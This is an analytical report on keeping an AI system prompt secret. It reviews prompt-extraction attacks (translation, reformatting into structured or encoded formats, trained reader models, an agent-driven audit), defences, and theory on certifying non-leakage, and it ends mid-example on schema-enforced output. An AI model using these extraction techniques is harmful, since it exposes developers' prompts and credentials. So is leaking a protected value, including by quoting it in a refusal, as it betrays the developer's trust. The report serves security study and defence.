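# Can constraints on a language model's output keep its system prompt secret?

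## What would it mean for a system prompt to stay secret?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Many companies that build products on language models rent one from a provider and adapt it with a system prompt, which is hidden text that a developer places before the user's messages. A system prompt typically sets the model's role, tone and output format, and gives some rules about what to discuss. Some also contain credentials, such as passwords or access codes.

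Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep a system prompt hidden. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) write in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that where anyone can rent the underlying model, the prompt may be the most significant part of the product, and whoever obtains it can more or less copy the product. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) add in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that prompts often contain safety policies and rules for using tools, so a leak can help an attacker prepare the next attack. A developer can tell the model to refuse requests for the prompt, or rely on the provider having trained it to refuse. Another approach is to restrict the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, so that certain outputs cannot occur however the model behaves. How much such a restriction can achieve depends on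 what "secret" means, and people use the word for requirements that differ considerably in strictness.

### A shop assistant and its discount code

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant on a rented model. The assistant's system prompt contains three paragraphs of instructions (be friendly, recommend products that are in stock, pass delivery complaints to a human) and one line with a discount code, 4831, which the assistant may apply to an order but must never disclose. The secret could be the code alone or the whole prompt, and the two need different treatment.

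Experimenters often use an even simpler version of this set-up. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the secret in the system prompt is a random 16-character string. The model either refuses to give the string or includes it in its answer.

The shop's code has 10,000 possible values, from 0000 to 9999. Information theory measures the size of a secret in bits. One bit is what you learn from a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Narrowing 10,000 candidates to one takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits, or about 3.3 bits per digit, and fourteen well-chosen yes/no questions are always enough. The 16-character string is a much larger secret, at about 95 bits if each character is a digit or a letter in either case. Small leaks matter for a secret as short as the shop's code, because someone who learns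 only the first digit has 1,000 candidates left to try at the checkout. Someone who learns nothing still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the code right with a single guess, so keeping it secret cannot mean reducing that chance to zero.

### How the prompt becomes an answer

Application code usually sends the model a list of messages, each with a role. Of the prompts that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected from real code, 64% had exactly two messages, and 96% of those pairs were a system message followed by a user message. Developers apparently treat the first as fixed configuration and the second as the changing input. According to Nayan and colleagues, larger applications also add the conversation so far, retrieved documents and tool output.

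A piece of formatting code, the chat template, joins these messages into one sequence of tokens, the words, fragments and symbols that make up the model's vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the most widely used layout, in which special marker tokens show where each role's text begins and ends. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that other model families use entirely different markers for the same roles. Some older models had no markers, and the application just added the user's text to the end of the prompt. Markers let the model distinguish the developer's text from the customer's, but the model still processes both as one input. Zhang and colleagues extracted prompts from models with such markers and from models without them. The line with 4831 is part of the input whenever the shop assistant computes its next token.

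The answer then grows one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the software that turns these probabilities into text, picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, and appends it to the sequence. The model computes new probabilities for the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the decoder picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

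Constrained decoding adds a step to this loop. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted output format. Before each pick, the decoder works out which tokens the schema allows next and applies a mask, which sets the probability of all the others to zero. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an allowed token as one that leaves at least one way of finishing the text in the permitted format. Checking this takes considerable computation because current vocabularies run from about 128,000 tokens (Llama 3) to 262,000 (Gemma 3) and the set of allowed tokens changes at every step.

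The mask has a simple formula, which Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, states for one step of generation. Write p(v) for the model's probability of token v, and Z for the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The decoder then draws from new probabilities q:

q(v) = p(v)/Z if v is allowed, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

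Suppose the shop assistant has a vocabulary of five tokens, and a customer asks it whether the first digit of the discount code is above 5. The schema allows two complete answers, "Yes" and "No".

| Token | p, from the model | Allowed? | q, after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | yes | 0.40 |
| No | 0.15 | yes | 0.60 |
| Sorry | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| 4831 | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| end of answer | 0.05 | no | 0 |

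The allowed tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, and dividing each token's probability by Z gives 0.40 and 0.60. If the decoder draws "No", only the end marker is allowed at the next step, so it gets probability 1 whatever the model computed, and the answer is complete.

The mask reduced the probability of the code being output from one in ten to zero. If the decoder works correctly, that guarantee holds however the question is phrased. The mask also removed "Sorry", the model's most probable response, so this assistant can no longer refuse, which matters once a caller can supply the schema. The mask did not change the ratio of "Yes" to "No", which the model computed as two to three with the code in its context.

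A schema can also change what the model computes. In a format such as JSON, where each value follows a named key, the decoder forces the key into the output and the model generates the value with that key in its context, so the key's wording in effect becomes part of the prompt. Le changed only the wording of one key, from a neutral label to an instruction to reason step by step. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics problems by almost 8 percentage points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12.

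### Who controls what

The developer writes the system prompt and can put her own checks between the model and the public. If she rents the model, she controls little else. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) describes a defence for a developer in this position, who can add text to the prompt but has no access to the model's weights or to the token probabilities that a mask acts on.

The provider runs the model, the chat template and the decoder. A renting developer therefore gets the masks that the provider's interface offers, and cannot install one of her own design. (A developer who runs an openly published model on her own machines plays both parts.)

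The caller is whoever sends requests to the application or its programming interface and sees the answers. Most callers are ordinary customers, but any may be an attacker. Callers send text and, on some services, a schema. Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any queries at any time, mix them with innocent ones, and adapt each to the previous answers, including refusals. Their attacker cannot see the model's internals or tamper with the software. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacker to about a hundred queries per prompt and spent less than a dollar on each prompt they attacked on GPT-4.

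Because the provider rents the same model to anyone, a caller can also write a system prompt like the shop's, insert his own codes, and study how the answers change with the code. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, build their attack on this kind of rehearsal. They collect answers for which they know the secret and use them to train a reader model, a second model that predicts the secret from the first one's outputs. The shop cannot detect the rehearsal because the caller does not query the shop's assistant during it.

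### How a secret gets out

In a verbatim leak, the assistant includes the secret unchanged in its answer, for example "4831". In a reworded leak, it gives the secret in another form, such as a translation, an encoding or a paraphrase. It might spell the digits out as words or write them backwards. Zhang and colleagues got reworded leaks from commercial services by asking for the output in languages that share few words with English, such as Finnish and Japanese, and translating the results back. When the translations from several languages agreed, the researchers could be fairly confident that they had the real prompt.

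In an inferred leak, the caller deduces the secret from outputs that do not contain it in any form. The yes/no answers in the toy example leak the secret this way. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) reports leaks of the same kind from an experiment in which models wrote short stories while holding a secret word they had been told not to mention or hint at. When the word was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

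### Three goals

The weakest goal a developer might set is that no answer the system can produce contains the secret string "4831". A program of a few lines can check each answer separately. Meeting this goal rules out verbatim leaks.

The next goal is that the caller cannot reconstruct the secret by any method. In Zhang and colleagues' standard formulation, a service with prompt p answers a query q with LM(p, q), and the caller sends queries a₁ to a_k and computes a guess from all the answers together. To make the goal definite, one must specify how many queries the caller gets and how much better than blind guessing the result may be. For the shop's code, one might require that the best guess after a hundred queries has at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of being right. For a long text, one must also decide what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues accept a guess that recovers at least 90%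 of the prompt's tokens in order.

An assistant can meet the first goal without meeting the second. Suppose the shop adds a blocklist, a rule that forbids certain strings and permits everything else, and its only entry is "4831". An assistant that replies "four, eight, three, one" has obeyed the rule and given the code away. Jawad and Brunel measured the same failure on whole prompts. They put a filter behind GPT-4.1-mini that suppressed any answer sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt, ran 59 known extraction attempts against it, and had another model judge whether the answers gave the prompt's content away. The filter cut the success rate from 59% to 3%. When the same attempts also asked for the answer in another language, the success rate was 59% without the filter and 48% with it. The filter worked as designed, but a translated prompt shares few five-word sequences with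 the original.

Forbidding the rewordings as well would not have kept the secret in a case from Holtzman and West, because there was nothing to forbid. The secret word appeared in none of their stories, under any condition, so a filter for that string would have passed every story. Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 read its own stories and had up to twenty guesses at the word, it named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

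Fairoze and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the shop's code. They told eight commercial models to protect a random number and then sent ordinary requests, for instance for a list of four-digit numbers. All eight models refused every direct request for the number, in 160 attempts. Yet a trained reader model recovered all four digits in 82% of cases from the answers of Claude Opus 4.6 and in 44% from those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for blind guessing. Fairoze and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to avoid a number they have been told to protect, which gives a clue to what it is. These are best-case figures for the attacker, who knows how long the secret is and picks whichever requests leak most. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, and for two of the eight models, the reader model did no better than chance at recovering four digits.

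The strongest goal is noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982 for computers that people with and without security clearance use side by side: whatever the cleared users do, the others must see the same outputs. For a system whose outputs are partly random, the requirement concerns probabilities. The caller's observations must have the same distribution whatever the secret is. In symbols, for any two codes s and s′ and any sequence of queries,

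Pr(answers | queries, code = s) = Pr(answers | queries, code = s′).

*Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) states the equivalent condition in general terms. The observation must be statistically independent of the secret, given what the observer may legitimately know. This condition is closely related to Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy for encrypted messages, which *Identification Under the Semantic Effective Secrecy Constraint* (2025) defines as leaking exactly zero bits of information.

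A mask can fall far short of noninterference, as the toy example shows. With 4831 in the prompt, the masked decoder answers "Yes" with probability 0.40. Suppose that with 7205 in the prompt, the probability would be 0.60. A caller who asked a hundred times would see about forty "Yes" answers in the first case and sixty in the second, and could tell which half of the range the first digit lies in, even though no answer contained a digit. Noninterference would require the same probability for all 10,000 codes. Fairoze and colleagues have this requirement in mind when they conclude that a defence must make the output distribution approximately invariant to the protected value.

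Noninterference also requires more than resistance to reconstruction. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme and image that could suggest the secret word, correct guesses of the exact word fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2, which comes close to meeting the second goal. But the secret still affected the text, because the models now conspicuously avoided anything related to the word. Readers asked which of two stories belonged to a given word picked the wrong one so consistently that reversing their choices would have worked well. For Opus 4.6, they were right only 25% of the time, when chance is 50%.

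Their closest result to noninterference was accidental. When asked for a short joke, Opus 4.6 told the same one about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and readers could do no better than chance. This still falls short of the strict definition, because the model told a joke about a library for the other four words. A caller who knew the pattern could have narrowed the 15 candidates to four on seeing that joke.

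The definition is awkward to enforce for two reasons. The first is that no single answer can violate it. An assistant could answer "No" whatever the code is, and the violation, if there is one, is that a different code would have changed how often it did so. A rule that inspects one output at a time, such as a mask or a blocklist, therefore doesn't check for the violation unless someone designed it with all the possible secrets in mind. The second reason is that noninterference allows the string itself to appear. An assistant that had never seen the code would sometimes write "4831" as an order number or a price, and a caller would learn nothing from it. An assistant that writes every four-digit number except the code meets the first goal but breaks the third, because the missing number reveals the code.

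Experiments cannot settle whether a system meets this standard, or the second goal in full generality, because the failure of one attack does not show that others would fail. Nayan and colleagues say of their own defence that lower measured leakage does not establish formal confidentiality.

### Instructions that are meant to show

For the discount code, noninterference is at least a coherent thing to want. The assistant can be friendly, recommend what is in stock and pass on complaints equally well whether the code is 4831 or 7205, so nothing in its job requires its answers to depend on the digits. (OWASP, a software-security foundation, advises developers to keep credentials out of system prompts altogether.)

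The developer wrote the three paragraphs of instructions, by contrast, to change the output. If the answers had the same distribution whatever the paragraphs said, the paragraphs would do nothing. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, measured how visible such instructions are in the output. They gave models from four families an original prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt from the same field, then compared the answers to identical questions. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers. The share was 43% for school mathematics problems, where prompts affect how a model sets out its reasoning, and under 2% for a general-knowledge test on which most questions have one standard answer. About 25 ordinary questions were enough to test whether a suspect service was running a copy of a given prompt.

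Researchers also try to recover hidden prompts from scratch, which is harder than recognising a prompt one already has. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a user who collects several outputs from a service and trains a model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from them.

So for behavioural instructions, the developer must settle for one of the weaker goals and say what it applies to. She can reasonably hope to keep the exact wording secret, but she can't stop customers from learning what it does. Someone who asks the shop assistant about kettles a few times will notice that it only recommends the ones in stock, and no constraint on decoding could hide this without also cancelling the instruction.

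## How reliably do models keep a prompt secret when told or trained to?

The simplest way to protect the shop's discount code is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant never to disclose it. The code, 4831, is still in the model's input and among its possible outputs. The added sentence only lowers the probability that the model will write the code, by an amount that depends on what the customer writes next. Providers train models to be helpful and follow instructions, and a request for the code is also an instruction. Jawad and Brunel describe the result as a conflict between the developer's rule and the attacker's command, which attackers have learned to win.

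Providers try to settle this conflict in training. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI observed that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from strangers. They defined an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything the model reads in a document or a tool's output. A provider teaches this hierarchy by training the model on examples where instructions conflict and the desired answer follows the higher-ranking one. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, this training makes models more robust, but the ranking is learned rather than built into the model's architecture. A model can therefore misjudge a request that is unlike its training examples.

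### Leaks from applications in use

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this protection fails in real products. They chose 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent each application extraction requests collected from public security communities, repeating every request ten times. Because the real prompts were hidden, they asked developers to confirm what they had recovered. When they couldn't reach a developer, they counted a leak only if consistent content appeared in at least seven of the ten repetitions and two researchers independently agreed. A model that generates the same plausible but false prompt every time could pass that check, so the measured leak rates may be somewhat too high.

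The leak rates on the six platforms, which the researchers anonymised as A to F, were 89.0%, 90.5%, 93.0%, 81.0%, 85.0% and 93.5% respectively. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts. In an earlier survey, Ogundoyin and colleagues found in 2025 that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had instructions in their prompts not to disclose them. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts secret also had such instructions, so we can't tell from this figure how much the instructions help. But even if all 136 had them, the leak rate among applications with instructions would still be about 80% (553 of 689).

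Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked, but only 1.6% of the leaking applications, about 17, exposed access secrets such as API keys (passwords that one program uses to call another), private endpoints or system identifiers. The developer of one, a popular travel planner, had put the key for a mapping service directly into the prompt. Such leaks were probably rare because few developers put secrets in prompts, since the measurement gives no evidence that models are less likely to leak a key than the text around it.

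Yang and colleagues also looked for the reason the instructions fail. They studied attention, the weights a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Combining 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 defensive instructions gave them 200,000 test cases per model. For each case they computed

defence share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv),

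where A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction and A_adv the average attention on those of the attack. The share tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, and the difference was already there at the first token of the answer. Their explanation is that a model scores earlier tokens by how well they match what it is about to write, and a request for the prompt matches better than a prohibition. An exponential function then turns the scores into weights, which enlarges small differences. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly a correlation. A model that is about to comply with a request would presumably attend to it more in any case, so the low share could be a symptom of the failure as much as its cause.

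### One code and 363 models

The measurement of deployed applications mixes good and bad prompts on many different models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* reports an audit, called Nevan, that gave every model the same system prompt. The audit covered all 363 models that could read and write text in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface, as of 6 October 2026. The prompt contained a random 16-character code and instructed the model never to reveal it in any form, explicitly including translation and riddles, and to refuse politely.

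The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a researcher steering it through a chat. A local program relayed the agent's messages and recorded a capture when the exact code appeared in an answer. The program hid the code from the agent so the agent could not carry it from one conversation into another.

The agent captured the code from 296 models. Another 50 answered but never wrote out the code. The agent discarded the remaining 17 because it could not attack them with text, for example because they only produced audio or were no longer available. The headline rate of eight in ten includes the discarded models in the total; among the other 346, the rate is 86%.

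At least 272 of the 300 successful conversations (the total includes four models released after the freeze) consisted of one user message. The first technique, a single request for a French translation, worked on 116 models, although the system prompt expressly prohibited translation. The other successful categories were requests to paraphrase or reformat the prompt, including into structured formats.

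The audit's design limits what these numbers show. Each model left the queue after its first capture, so the agent never measured how often a given technique works on a given model. A model that leaks in every conversation counts the same as one that leaked once by chance. Because the agent tried French first and stopped after one capture per model, the 119 captures that involved French don't show that French is especially effective. A model might also guard something labelled as a customer's credit card number more carefully than the meaningless, unexplained code used here, but the audit did not test this. Exact matching, on the other hand, makes the count too low, since it would miss an answer with the code spelled backwards.

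The 50 models that resisted extraction are the best evidence in favour of training. They include the newest from several large developers, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Late in the campaign, the researcher and the agent ran about 2,700 conversations with the hardest models, using thirteen families of techniques, and got only one more capture. A provider's training can evidently make extraction hard, at least for this attacker.

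But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. Hermes 3 405B, an older open model, also kept it secret, but the 70-billion-parameter version did not. The audit does not explain these differences, and without repeated trials, some may be due to luck. One of the 50 models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, refused selectively in a way that might let a caller work out the code.

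### Refusals that contain the secret

A model can leak a secret while refusing to reveal it, so a refusal isn't always a success for the developer. Lee and Lee (2026) found this in *Subjects, Not Authors*, a paper on AI agents that handle shared business data under contractual restrictions. In one experiment, they gave nine model configurations 20 adversarial tasks, five times each, with a protected value already in the model's input. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of the 895 valid trials (5.8%). The model complied with the request in 25 of those trials, but in the other 27 it quoted the value while refusing.

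The shop's assistant would make the same mistake if it replied, "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that the code is 4831." Models often mention what they are refusing to share, and the most specific way to mention the code is to state it. A developer who tests her assistant by counting refusals would record this answer as a success. Leaks of both kinds came mostly from a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked, so this too varies with the model.

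The finding also weakens a claim in Nevan's *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, which treats each capture as proof that a model ranked the user's instruction above the developer's. Exact matching cannot establish that, because it would also count a refusal that quoted the code. The code leaks either way, but better training on the instruction hierarchy would not necessarily stop a refusal from leaking the code, because the model has already ranked the instructions correctly.

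### How much better wording helps

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed prohibition protects a system prompt better than a plain one. They used four models and system prompts they already knew. They compared a prompt with no defence, one with a generic instruction not to reveal it, and one that also described the known types of attack and how to respond to each. They then compared the extracted text with the real prompt using semantic similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of the two texts, where 1 means the same content.

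| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Attacks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the average score by 6% but slightly raised Claude's. The detailed instruction lowered the average by 18%. These figures are not leak rates and are hard to convert into them. Two unrelated system prompts would probably score well above zero because system prompts resemble each other, so a drop from 0.719 to 0.587 may represent a larger loss of real information than 18%. The table does support the ranking of the three defences on average, and the conclusion that describing the attacks helps more than only prohibiting disclosure.

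*Just Ask* is better known for a more dramatic result, a 100% success rate against 41 commercial models. The attacker there was a coding agent that chose among 28 tactics. For each tactic it added the success rate so far to a bonus for having tried it rarely,

score = r̄ + √2 · √(ln N / n),

where r̄ is the tactic's success rate, n the number of times the agent has used it and N the number of attempts overall, and it then picked the highest score. But "success" meant that texts obtained in different ways resembled each other with a score of at least 0.7. Zheng and colleagues had no real prompts to compare most of them with. They class 68% of the recovered prompts as weak reconstructions that contain a basic identity and generic guidelines, and only 2% as verbatim. Eleven of the 41 models even named the wrong developer, which the researchers attribute to training data contaminated by other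 models' output. Some of the recovered text may therefore never have been in a system prompt. The checks against known prompts are more convincing: for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt xAI has published, the similarity was 0.89.

Jawad and Brunel got much larger reductions by letting a computer search for the wording. Their method, PSM, leaves the developer's prompt P as it is and appends a protective suffix S. The search looks for a suffix that solves

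minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ.

L is a leakage score, roughly the largest share of the prompt that any of 50 attacks recovers in order. U measures how well the model answers ordinary questions, relative to the unprotected prompt, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of U, for instance 0.9. A language model proposes five suffixes, and a program scores them. The language model then receives the ten best suffixes so far, with their scores, and proposes five more. Ten rounds of this produce the final suffix.

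They then tested the suffixes on attacks not used in the search, and another model judged whether each answer revealed the prompt's meaning. On application-style prompts with GPT-4.1-mini, a set of politely worded requests succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 47% with a plain instruction and 4% with the suffix. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 54%, 40% and 13%. Requests for a translation succeeded 48% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini with the filter for five-word sequences, but only 6% with the suffix. Ordinary answers were about as good with the suffix as without it.

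This is a real improvement, and a developer who rents a model can use it. But the rates are averages over attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. With the suffix in place, the 59 known extraction attempts succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini 5% of the time across 30 prompts. One or two prompts could have leaked to every attempt while the rest were safe, or each of the 30 could have leaked to about three attempts. The attacks also came from fixed lists. Nobody adapted an attack to the suffix, and Jawad and Brunel don't promise that the protection transfers to new kinds of attack.

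A provider with access to the model's internals has stronger options. Yang and colleagues compared seven published defences on their three open models. They had a language model score how much of the prompt each attack revealed, from 1 to 10. Four defences that add text to the prompt left scores between 5.3 and 7.1. Two that replace the written prompt with learned numerical vectors lowered scores to between 1.1 and 2.0, but they also reduced the quality of ordinary answers from about 6–7.6 out of 10 to about 4–5.3. Their own method keeps the written prompt and adds a few learned vectors after the defensive instruction to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. They report similar protection with answers that are on average over 33% more usable. All of these methods still act on the model's probabilities.

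### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the shop's developer picks one of the resistant models, adds an optimised suffix and runs a thousand extraction attempts, all of which fail. This shows only that the assistant resisted those thousand requests with the decoder settings she used, although a single leak would have proved it insecure.

Feng and Stiller (2026) made this asymmetry precise in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They treat the model as a program M that takes a prompt p and a string r of m random bits and returns an answer M(p; r). The random bits represent the decoder's random choices. A second program J, the judge, returns 1 if the answer counts as a leak and 0 otherwise. The leak probability q(p) of a prompt is the share of the 2^m random strings for which J(M(p; r)) = 1. When m = 0, there is no randomness, so q(p) is either 0 or 1.

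Their theorems assume a single exchange, a fixed finite vocabulary, and limits on the length of the prompt and the answer. M and J must be described explicitly and run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The length limits and m count towards that size by their value, not their number of digits. The results use classes from complexity theory. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. The complete problems of a class are its hardest.

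1. Deciding whether any prompt and random string produce a leak is NP-complete, with or without randomness.
2. With m = 0, deciding that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. Unless NP = co-NP, which most specialists doubt, there can be no general scheme of short certificates that a deterministic program checks in polynomial time, with a valid one for every safe system and none for an unsafe one.
3. With randomness, counting the random strings that make one given prompt leak is #P-complete (#P is the class of such counting problems), and computing q(p) exactly is #P-hard. Deciding whether q(p) ≤ τ for every prompt, where the threshold τ is part of the input, lies in co-NP^PP, the class co-NP with free answers to questions about whether a majority of random strings has some property.
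4. That decision is complete for co-NP^PP, both when τ is part of the input and when it is any fixed rational number strictly between 0 and 1. For τ = 0 it is co-NP-complete.
5. With m = 0, suppose one may modify the system by a change of limited length. Deciding whether some change preserves a given list of harmless answers and prevents a leak on every prompt is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP and co-NP.

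The first two theorems explain why attackers have the easier job. An attacker can prove that a leak exists by showing a request that anyone can run. A developer who claims there is no leak has to prove it for every possible request, and in general no comparably short proof exists. The fifth theorem describes an idealised version of PSM's task, finding a suffix that works against every attack without changing ordinary answers. PSM looks for a suffix that works against 50 attacks instead, which makes the search feasible but gives up the guarantee.

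These are worst-case results about a whole class of programs, so they don't show that any particular commercial model is impossible to certify. Feng and Stiller identify restricted kinds of attention model for which certification takes polynomial time. But the theorems assume an explicit description of the model, which a developer who rents one doesn't have. If she can only send requests and look at the answers, she would have to try every prompt to be certain, even with m = 0. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ prompts of exactly ten tokens.

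Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited test misses when the results of the full test are known. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise fictitious 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them. The secrets were in the models' weights, not in a system prompt, so this tests trained refusal more than prompt secrecy. They ran a fixed set of 4,096 prompts on each of 48 combinations of secret and trained model, and 30 combinations leaked on at least one prompt.

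They then calculated what a tester would have seen who tried only 256 of the 4,096, chosen at random. If w of N prompts leak and the tester tries B of them, the probability of missing every leak is

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a model with one leaking prompt, that comes to 1 − 256/4,096, or 94%. Averaged over the 30 leaking combinations, it was 41%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single leaking prompt, the tester would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096.

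Even testing the whole set did not always show whether a secret would leak. One secret stayed hidden on all 4,096 prompts when the researchers ran them one at a time, but leaked on one prompt when they ran them in batches of eight. An automated search using other prompts also recovered it. The search used a measure of how much of the secret each answer matched, which a real attacker usually doesn't have. Across the 423 secret-and-model pairs with trained refusals in this search, an average of 82% of the secrets remained unrecovered after 16 queries each, but only 51% after 256, so stopping at 16 would have made the training look much more effective.

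The proofs and experiments cover only leaks that the judge can recognise in a single answer. Even the most thorough test could miss a series of yes/no answers that together reveal the first digit of 4831. For leaks the judge can recognise, Feng and Stiller point to one guarantee that requires no knowledge of how the model behaves. A trusted filter outside the model replaces every answer the judge flags with a fixed harmless one, so no flagged answer can reach the caller, whatever the model was told or trained to do.

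## What changes when the caller chooses the output format?

In most of the tests described so far, the model could answer in any form, so it could always refuse. A caller who influences the answer's format can make refusal less likely, and sometimes impossible.

A caller has the least control over the output format when he can only ask for one in his message, such as a table. Every customer of the shop can do this, and the model can ignore the request. A caller has more control if he can supply a schema, which the application passes to the model as text with a request to follow it. The model will usually comply, but it can still reply with a plain sentence. The caller has the most control when the decoder enforces his schema, because the mask then rules out every answer that doesn't fit.

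OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only that the answer is valid JSON, whereas its Structured Outputs feature makes the answer match a particular schema. Whoever sends the request to OpenAI, normally the developer, chooses the setting. The shop's customers could choose a schema only if her application passed their choice on to OpenAI, as a service meant for other companies' programs might.

### Asking for a format in the message

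Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether models that refuse a direct request disclose the same material when the caller asks for it in a particular format. They wrote 80 system prompts for settings such as finance and healthcare, each containing explicitly sensitive material, such as an access key or a confidential policy. They kept the 46 whose sensitive contents no model disclosed when asked directly. They then repeatedly sent each model the same request for the system prompt, changing only the name of the format. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether each answer disclosed anything.

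The formats fall into four classes. Structured formats, such as JSON, arrange text in named fields. Log and protocol formats imitate the files and messages computers produce for each other. Character-level transformations change the letters, for example by shifting each one along the alphabet. Symbolic encodings, such as Morse code, replace letters with other signs.

The published averages for these classes are hard to compare across models. For four of the seven models, they are too high to be averages of the rates for individual formats, and appear instead to be the share of prompts that leaked with at least one format in the class. The following figures are averages of the individual rates for all seven models, as percentages of system prompts.

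| Model | Structured formats | Logs and protocols | Character-level | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 49 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77 | 39 | 22 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 35 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81 | 60 | 34 | 17 |
| Mistral Small | 70 | 64 | 34 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 70 | 65 | 51 | 10 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 54 | 34 | 21 | 0 |
| Average | 68 | 49 | 28 | 10 |

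The four classes come in the same order for every model. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a model treats a request for a structured format as a harmless conversion of text it already has, not as a request for disclosure. That fits the high rates on the left of the table. The low rates on the right could also arise because a model that garbles a long text in Morse code leaks nothing. The researchers dropped formats that a model could not handle in a trial run, but a model might manage a short phrase and still fail on a whole prompt.

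Leak rates also differ widely between formats of the same class. GPT-4.1-mini leaked 91% and 96% of the prompts in two formats used for configuration files, but only 24% in JSON. JSON had the lowest leak rate of the three structured formats for five of the seven models.

These rates are not the probability that an access key gets out. The judge counted any fragment or paraphrase of the system prompt as a leak, so an answer that gave away only the assistant's role would count. The comparison with direct requests is also less clean than it looks. The direct questions asked for the sensitive items, while the format requests asked for the system prompt as a whole, so some of the increase may come from asking for something different. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats. (The last three models' rates are fractions of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, so the researchers apparently ran fewer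 than 46 on them.)

Most of the models were old or small, and none was among the strongest available when the study appeared in April 2026. The researchers deliberately chose models that don't reason at length before answering. Some of the newest models did not reveal their code at any point in the October audit, which also included requests to reformat the prompt.

Better wording reduced leaks here too. Sahu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite each system prompt to explicitly prohibit disclosing it in part or in a form from which it could be reconstructed, and to put confidentiality above any request about format. The average leak rate for structured formats fell from 68% to 28%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 54% to 6%, but for Llama 3 8B only from 81% to 57%. GPT-4.1-mini still leaked 63% of the prompts in its worst format. Like the other defences that add text to the prompt, this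 one made refusal more likely but did not guarantee it.

### How an enforced schema removes a refusal

Suppose the shop passes a caller's schema on to the provider. A caller asks for the discount code and supplies a schema with a single field, whose value must be a four-digit number. The model is well trained, and when the decoder reaches the value, 95% of the probability is on tokens that begin a refusal. To keep the table short, assume that each four-digit number is one token and that only three of them have nonzero probability.

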